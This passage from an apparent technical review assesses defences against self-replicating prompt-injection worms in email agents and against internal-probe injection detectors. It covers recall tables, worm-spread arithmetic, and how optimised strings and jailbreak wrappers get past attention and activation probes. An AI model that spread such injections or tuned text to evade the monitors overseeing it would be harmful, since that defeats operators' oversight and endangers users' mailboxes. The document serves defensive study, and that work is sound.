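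The headline result, a recall of 100% with a false positive rate of 1.5% (about one false alarm in 66 drafts), came from training and test examples that used the same self-replicating prompt. The researchers then changed the harmful goal, the jailbreak wording or the mailbox. The table gives results at the default threshold, except in the last column, where the threshold is reset for each dataset to catch every contaminated case.

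| Test data | Recall | Clean drafts flagged | Clean drafts flagged at 100% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, Enron emails | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| New goal, odd persona | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| New goal, phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| New goal, advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| New jailbreak wordings | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Same prompt, Hillary Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

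The very poor results in the last column may be misleading. Cohen and colleagues labelled a draft as a worm whenever the prompt contained the contaminated email, whether or not the model copied anything. If the model ignored the instruction in a few cases, catching those drafts would require flagging nearly everything. With the phishing goal, the detector missed only about 10 of 1,500 drafts at the default threshold, and some of those may have been harmless.

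The results at the default threshold are a better guide, and they are good. Recall stayed high on wordings that were not in the classifier's training data, probably because copying looks much the same whatever the wording. The classifier did worst on the new mailbox, where one in eight clean drafts raised an alarm.

The Virtual Donkey can stop a draft before the user sends it, but it can't stop an action that an agent takes while writing. It also relies on the copy resembling its source. Heavy rewording would reduce the overlap, and an agent's recommendation of an add-on may share very little text with the message that infected the agent. Cohen and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks, and they say the detector might be vulnerable to them.

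### Blocking re-entry

Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, tracks where text came from and restricts what an agent can do after reading it, without trying to recognise attacks. Their central idea is that saving contaminated text does no harm by itself, but the text becomes dangerous if the agent later rereads it while still able to do something risky, such as sending a message or changing a setting.

When an agent reads a message from outside, the software around the agent marks its current state as contaminated, even if the message is harmless. Any note the agent writes while contaminated gets the same mark. When a scheduled check later tries to load that note, the software refuses unless the agent has first given up its risky permissions. The standing instructions are sealed, so the agent can't edit them while it is running. Text can enter long-term memory only in a fixed format that has no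 room for commands. If the agent tries to forward something while contaminated, the software blocks the action or asks for approval.

Rewording doesn't affect this, because the mark depends on the text's source, not its words. Zha and Wang also prove that a worm can't complete the cycle of saving, rereading and acting if the software controls every relevant read and action, never loses a mark, and marks everything a contaminated agent writes. The proof doesn't establish whether a particular framework meets those conditions, and a single unmonitored way of reading a file would violate them.

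There is little quantitative evidence for the defence. The researchers tested it on one of their three frameworks, where it blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated. They say that ordinary work continued, but they don't report how many trials they ran, how often the defence wrongly blocked actions or how much delay it added.

That missing rate matters because an email assistant reads outside messages all day and sending a reply counts as a risky action, so under a strict reading of the rules nearly every reply would need approval. The Virtual Donkey interrupted 1 to 12% of clean drafts at its default threshold. A defender could use a detector to decide which blocked actions a person needs to see, but then the detector's misses would matter again.

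### How much recall stops the spread

A detector can contain a worm without catching every copy. Let R be the average number of new agents that each infected agent infects. Then

R = contacts × chance of copying × (1 − recall)

The contacts are the other agents that receive the prompt from one infected agent. The chance of copying is the probability that a recipient without a detector becomes infected and passes the prompt on. The number of infections tends to grow if R is above 1, and the chain dies out if R is below 1.

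With 5 contacts and a 0.6 chance of copying, R is 3 without a detector, and recall must exceed two thirds to bring it below 1. Once R is below 1, one initial infection leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) infected agents in total. At 70% recall, R is 0.9 and the average total is 10. At 80% recall the average total is 2.5, and at 90% it is about 1.4. A detector just above the threshold therefore still allows sizeable outbreaks.

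Zhang and colleagues do the same calculation without a detector, assuming 5 contacts per interaction cycle. They get an R of 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5, so a detector would need recall above 76% and 50%, respectively. But they use the overall success rate, which leaves out agents that pass the prompt on without carrying out its harmful part. Kimi-K2.5 passed it on in 55% of trials, compared with an overall success rate of 40%. Using 55% raises R to 2.75 and the required recall to 64%.

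The recall needed is much higher when infections last. If operators clean up 5% of infected agents in each cycle, as the study assumes, an agent stays infected for an average of 20 cycles. At 5 contacts per cycle, that is 100 contacts, and with a 0.6 chance of copying, recall would have to exceed 98.3%. The true figure would be lower because many of those contacts would be with the same few agents, but a recall of two thirds would clearly not always be enough.

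The recall in the formula also has to be measured on prompts that the receiving agent would otherwise copy. A detector that mainly catches attacks the model would have ignored can score well on a benchmark but does little to reduce R. Repeated attempts, like those in AgentWorm, give the prompt more chances to get past a detector.

An alarm prevents more infections if the software also isolates the agent that sent the message. An infected agent would then get an average of (1 − recall)/recall messages past the detector before its first alarm. At 50% recall, an average of one message would get through and cause 0.6 new infections, however many contacts the agent has. The break-even recall falls to 37.5%. However, false alarms would also isolate healthy agents. With a 1% false positive rate, a healthy agent would be isolated after an average of 100 messages.

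### When every agent runs the same detector

This arithmetic assumes that each message has an independent chance of being caught. That assumption fails badly if every agent runs the same detector, because a text classifier gives the same score to the same text each time. A copy that passes one agent's classifier will therefore pass all of them.

A detector that catches 90% of self-replicating prompts in a test can still let some spread unchecked if it either always catches a given prompt or always misses it. With 5 contacts and a 0.6 chance of copying, the one prompt in ten that it misses spreads with R = 3, as if there were no detector. The formula gives R = 0.3 if the 90% catch rate is applied to every exposure. An attacker who tries 20 unrelated prompts has an 88% chance that the detector always misses at least one. Isolating senders doesn't help against such a prompt, because the detector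 never raises an alarm.

The prompts in circulation are also a biased sample, because every copy that reaches a second agent has already passed a detector. Recall on later copies can therefore be far below recall on the original test set. Rewording makes the outcome less predictable, since a detector may catch a changed copy after missing the version it came from. But only the versions that pass are copied again, so the surviving copies could become harder to detect even if nobody is trying to improve them.

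Detectors that use internal signals may give somewhat less uniform results across agents than a text classifier. Attention and activations depend on the user's task and the other text in the prompt, so the same copy could score differently in a summary request and a scheduling request. Known-answer detection uses a new key each time, which might also change a borderline result. None of the four studies measured how often different agents miss the same prompt, so it is unknown how much this variation helps detection.

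Using different detectors would help, but probably less than one would hope. If a company divides its agents equally among several detectors and a prompt passes only one of them, two detectors would protect half the contacts and reduce R from 3 to 1.5, which is still enough for growth. Three would reduce it to exactly 1, so the company would need four to bring it below 1. Detectors trained on the same public datasets may share blind spots, in which case even four may not be enough. Running several detectors on every message would protect each agent better but cause more false alarms.

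A useful test would send each self-replicating prompt to many agents with different tasks and report how many catch it. Average recall of 90% could mean that nine agents in ten catch every prompt, which would quickly end the outbreak in the example above. It could also mean that every agent misses the same tenth of the prompts, which in that example would spread unchecked.

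## Internal detectors under attacks optimised against them

The surviving copies of a self-replicating prompt could become harder to detect without anyone intending it. An attacker who knows the detector can also make prompts harder to detect on purpose, and high scores on existing attacks don't reliably predict how well the detector will catch these. DataSentinel caught almost every existing attack but as few as 1.5% of the inputs that Choudhary and colleagues adapted to it. Researchers have run fewer such tests on detectors that read attention or activations, mostly on their own detectors and with small samples.

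### What the attacker can see

An attacker with text-only access can send an email and, at best, watch what the assistant does. With query access, the attacker can also submit texts to the detector and learn whether it flags them, as participants in LLMail-Inject could. With full access, the attacker has the weights of both the model and the detector, and can compute how a change to the text would change the detector's score without sending anything.

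Attackers may have more access than the operator expects. Internal detectors often run on open-weight models, so an attacker who knows which model the operator uses can download it. If the operator also uses a published detector, the attacker has full access. An operator can keep a probe's weights secret by training it on private examples, but an attacker might be able to train a similar enough probe on public data to help with the attack. In most of the tests below, the attacker has the real detector, so the results don't show how much secrecy would help.

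A linear probe is vulnerable to an attacker with full access because its verdict depends on a single number. The earlier toy probe, with weights w = (1, 2, 0.5) and a threshold of 0, gave the activation (0.8, −0.3, 1.2) a score of 0.4. The smallest change that lowers the score to the threshold has a length of 0.4 divided by the length of w, or about 0.17. This is only 12% of the activation's length, and it changes the activation to about (0.72, −0.45, 1.16).

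Real activations are much longer, with 2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B. The probe checks only one weighted sum of those numbers, so an attacker could in principle lower that sum without changing whatever else in the activation makes the model obey. But the attacker can only choose words, and each word changes many of the numbers at once. Experiments have to show whether a search can find text that lowers the sum and still works as an attack.

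### A probe at the layer with the most influence over obedience

Wen, Liu and colleagues (a different team from the Wen and colleagues who tested TaskTracker) tested this on their own probe in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (September 2026). They wanted to find where in Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, an injected instruction takes control of the answer. The model played a customer-service agent that was allowed to discuss only its company's products. The attacks in the main experiment were direct injections, in which users told the model to do something else in their own messages rather than through tool output or email.

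To test which layers influence whether the model obeys an attack, the researchers took attacks it had obeyed and replaced the activation of the prompt's last token at one layer with the average activation from attacks it had resisted. Replacements up to layer 18 had little effect, while those at layer 24 made the model resist about 90% of the attacks it had obeyed. Random vectors of the same size had much less effect. A probe could distinguish attacks from harmless messages with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, so information about an attack's presence was available long before the layers where a replacement could change the outcome.

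The researchers predicted that layer 24 would also be a good place for a detector. To make the test hard, they wrote 100 harmless questions that used vocabulary typical of attacks. A probe at layer 24 reached an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.888 at layer 1 and 0.892 at layer 36. A text classifier from ProtectAI reached 0.709 on the same questions. The layer-24 probe also caught every attack in which numbers replaced some of the letters, while the layer-1 probe caught 13%.

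The researchers then gave an attacker full access and optimised a single string, added to every attack, to lower the layer-24 score while keeping the model obedient. At a 5% false positive rate, the probe's recall fell from 1.00 to 0.475, below the text classifier's, which fell only from 0.625 to 0.600 on the same inputs. The optimisation had exploited something specific to the probe.

The exact size of the drop is uncertain. All four recall figures are multiples of 1/40, so the test may have used only 40 attacks. In that case, the classifier missed just one more attack than before, and the probe's true recall could be from about 0.33 to 0.63. Wen and colleagues report that the model still complied with the attacks but don't say how often, so the string might have made some attacks fail. They conclude that the probe is useful as an additional signal that takes little compute, but shouldn't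 be the only defence.

### BASIS and its two attention probes

*BASIS*, published in August 2026, describes a detector of the same name that reads attention weights. Like AttnDA, it uses the focus scores of all heads, but it feeds them to two logistic regressions, a presence probe and an obedience probe. The presence probe learns to separate clean texts from contaminated ones. The obedience probe trains only on contaminated texts and learns to predict which ones the model will follow. The researchers labelled these texts by running the model once on each attack and checking its answer.

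Training penalises nonzero weights, so each probe keeps only the heads useful for its task. For Qwen3-8B, the presence probe kept about 10 heads, mostly ones whose attention moved towards the external text during attacks. The obedience probe kept 100 to 300 heads, whose focus scores moved in both directions. The two probes used largely different heads.

BASIS blocks a text only if both probes score above their thresholds, to avoid refusing a user's task because of an injection the model would have ignored. In one test with a plain, undefended instruction, Qwen3-8B ignored 322 of 500 attacks. Attention Tracker blocked all 322, while BASIS blocked 12.4% of them. But 1.6% of all 500 attacks got past BASIS and succeeded. Averaged over six models and four tasks, BASIS blocked 93.2% of the attacks that worked and 18.4% of those that didn't.

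This rule suits an application that reads a text once and discards it, but not a quarantine, which also has to catch injections that the first model ignores.

The researchers also tested whether the presence probe transfers between attacks. They trained a separate probe on each of six attack templates and tested every probe on all six, in four combinations of task and instruction. All 144 AUROCs were 1.000. But the test was very easy. Every template ends with the same fixed line and demands that the model output one of the same 98 short strings, so a probe trained on one template has already been trained on much of the content of the others. Attention Tracker also had a perfect AUROC on this data, yet it did little better than chance on AgentDojo. The transfer result is therefore weak evidence about how BASIS would handle an unfamiliar attack.

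In the more informative adaptive test, the attacker had full access, including to the probes' scores, and optimised each text to succeed while lowering one probe's score. The attacker tried a gradient-based search and an evolutionary search that favours fluent text. Each condition had 50 texts, and the baseline was 500 existing attacks.

| Probe under attack | Search | Attack success without BASIS | Attack success with BASIS |
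|---|---|---|---|
| None | Existing attacks | 10% | 0.6% |
| Obedience | Gradient-based | 90% | 24% |
| Obedience | Evolutionary | 100% | 0% |
| Presence | Gradient-based | 100% | 0% |
| Presence | Evolutionary | 98% | 0% |

The attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 24%, mostly because BASIS caught a smaller share of the attacks that the model obeyed. With the help of the obedience probe, it had caught 94% of these among existing attacks, but it caught only 73.3% (33 of 45) among the optimised texts. The model also obeyed the optimised texts more often, but only about 5% of them would have succeeded if recall had stayed at 94%.

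Three of the four optimised attacks failed completely, but zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 6%. An attacker would also use the fourth method, which worked. Evasive text may exist that the failed searches didn't find, and the tests covered only one model, one task and one instruction.

The rule for combining the probes probably made the successful attack easier. BASIS blocks a text only when both probes raise an alarm, so an attacker needs to evade only one. Some of the 12 texts that got through may still have set off the presence probe, though the paper doesn't report how many. Blocking on that alarm alone would have stopped any that did. Blocking on either alarm would force an attacker to evade both probes, but it would also bring back the unnecessary refusals that BASIS was designed to avoid.

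### Repairing a probe by pooling its scores differently

Some evasions exploit how a detector combines its readings, and the defender can fix those without a new signal. If a detector averages scores over all the tokens in a text, a short attack disappears in a long one. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, describe a remedy for a probe that detects harmful requests, not injections. They give each token a weight that grows with its own score:

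pooled score = Σ softmax(τs)ₜ · sₜ

Here sₜ is the score of token t, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The constant τ controls how much of the weight goes to the highest-scoring tokens.

Suppose that 10 tokens of a harmful request score 4 each, 90 harmless tokens score −1 each, and the threshold is 0. The plain average is −0.5, so the probe does not flag the text. With τ = 1, the pooled score is about 3.7, and the probe flags it. Another 900 harmless tokens lower the average to −0.95 and the pooled score to about 2.0, still well above the threshold. In the researchers' own test, the detector kept flagging the request when an attacker appended 256 sentences to dilute it.

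The same idea might help an injection probe find one contaminated sentence in a long tool output, although nobody has shown that in these tests. It could also increase false alarms, because a long clean document has more tokens that could score high by chance.

Better pooling doesn't help if the attacker can lower the high scores. When Bosco and Srinivasan optimised attacks against their deployed detector, attack success rose from 3.7% to 15.3%. On Falcon-Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention, the detector still fired on all 100 optimised prompts. On another model, RWKV-6, a well-known jailbreak wrapper cut the detection rate from 100% to 0%, even though nobody had optimised it against the detector.

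Detecting every attack means little if the detector also flags harmless prompts of the same form. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports one adaptive condition in which a jailbreak probe on a Llama model also flagged 100% of the matching harmless prompts. Similarly, when Bosco and Srinivasan trained their probe only on plain prompts, it flagged every harmless prompt placed in a jailbreak wrapper on both transformers they tested. Adding wrapped harmless prompts to the training data fixed this on those models, much as clean twins helped Kale and Vishwanath's probes.

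### Must a successful attack leave a trace?

Gupta and Tembey point out that a model has to use an injected instruction to follow it, which is a reason to expect some internal signals to resist this kind of optimisation. An attacker can disguise the wording of an injection, but the attack fails if the injection no longer influences the answer. A detector that measured this influence would be much harder to evade than one that looks for the presence of an instruction.

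The argument is right about the model's computation as a whole, but a detector reads only a small part of it, and the injected instruction may influence the model through other parts. A head's attention weight shows how much it reads from a token but not what the token's vector contains. Earlier layers may already have copied the instruction's content into other tokens, including formatting tokens that the focus score ignores. In Qwen3-4B, most of the influence had built up before layer 24. Replacing only the output of that layer's attention heads reversed 21% of the obeyed attacks, while replacing the whole activation reversed about 90%.

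Ordinary attacks show the expected pattern. Attention Tracker did better on attacks that models obeyed, and *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memories, found that attention to the injected text correlated with attack success in every vulnerable model. But these correlations come from attacks that nobody had optimised against an attention detector. When Gupta and Tembey rewrote some of their attacks, they used only the model's answers as feedback, not the detectors' scores.

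The two stress tests count against a strong version of the argument. The layer-24 probe reads the activation where a change most clearly affects obedience, and optimisation still halved its recall. This doesn't test the argument cleanly, though, because the probe mainly detects whether an injection is present. Qwen3-4B obeyed only 28% of the attacks in the main set. If that share also holds for the detection test, an overall AUROC of 0.993 requires at least 0.990 on the attacks that the model resisted. In that case, the probe detects even resisted attacks almost perfectly, and an attacker may be able to hide the injection from it without weakening the injection's influence on the model.

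BASIS provides a more direct test because its obedience probe was trained on the model's actual behaviour. The only optimised attack that succeeded targeted this probe, yet BASIS caught 73% of the texts that the model obeyed in that condition. This is higher than the layer-24 probe's 47.5%, but the two tests used different models, signals and thresholds, so the comparison can't show that obedience signals are more robust.

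Before an agent starts generating, its activations may show little sign of whether it will obey an injected instruction. Wen and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on InjecAgent and AgentDojo tasks. A probe detected the presence of an attack perfectly, but a probe for obedience reached an AUROC of only 0.72 on InjecAgent and 0.54 on AgentDojo. The samples were small, with 62 and 24 attacks. Replacing a single activation affected the agent's behaviour no more than a random vector did. They suggest that an agent settles on an action over several generated steps, which would mean that a detector that reads only the prompt gets an incomplete signal.

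A fairer test would be to train a presence probe and an obedience probe on the same model, optimise equally hard against each, and record how many attacks still work as the scores fall. If the argument is right, lowering the obedience score should make more attacks fail than lowering the presence score. LLMail-Inject offers only a weak hint of this effect.

### Combining detectors that fail differently

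The string that halved the layer-24 probe's recall barely affected the text classifier, so a defender might run both and block a text if either raises an alarm. Under attack, the probe missed 52.5% of the texts and the classifier missed 40%. If the misses were independent, both would miss

0.525 × 0.400 = 0.21

of the texts, and the combined recall would be about 0.79. That is a large improvement over either detector alone. But false alarms add up as well. With a 5% false positive rate for each detector, the combination would flag 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%, of clean texts if their false alarms were also independent. To keep the total near 5%, the defender would have to hold each detector to about 2.5%, and recall at that stricter threshold would probably be lower.

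Wen and colleagues don't report how many texts both detectors missed. Given the separate recalls, the combined recall could be as low as 0.60, if the probe caught nothing that the classifier missed, or as high as 1.00, if they never missed the same text. The figure of 0.79 assumes that the two detectors' misses are independent.

A small test of text-level detectors supports the general idea. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) attacked the detector in his own open-source package that looks for changes in writing style. Its detection rate fell from 100% to 0%, but the package's full set of detectors caught all 20 adapted inputs. They caught 14 without the machine-learning classifier. However, he adapted the inputs to evade only the style detector.

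The same limitation applies to the 0.79. The classifier kept its recall of 0.600 because the attacker was optimising only against the probe. An attacker who knows about both detectors can include both scores in the search. The classifier's recall could then fall too, and the two detectors' misses would no longer be independent, because the search would favour texts that both miss.

Even if optimising against one detector had no effect on the other, the pair would give limited protection against an attacker who can test texts in advance. If each new candidate had a 21% chance of passing both detectors, the attacker would need about five candidates on average to find one that passes, compared with about two for the probe alone. Adding the second detector would therefore multiply the attacker's work by about two and a half, which is useful but much less reassuring than one might expect from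 a recall of 0.79.

Combining the two detectors could work better if evading one makes it harder to evade the other. Changes that get text past the probe may make its wording look stranger to the classifier, and the text must still get the model to follow the injected instructions. In LLMail-Inject, far fewer teams beat the combined defences than beat TaskTracker alone, but the teams could not use the detectors' weights to optimise their attacks, so the competition doesn't show what attackers with full access could do.

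A self-replicating prompt faces two further obstacles, though this is an untested inference. If it relies on an optimised string to pass the detector, each infected agent has to copy that string accurately. An agent that summarises or rewords the message may drop the string, in which case the next detector receives an ordinary injection. The string may also fail against a probe on a different model, because the attacker tuned it to one model's activations. Neither obstacle applies where agents copy messages word for word and all run the same model and detectors.

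How many searches an attacker can run depends on their access. Testing against the live system is slow and conspicuous if the operator suspends senders after a few alarms. An attacker with copies of the model and both detectors can test offline without alerting the operator.
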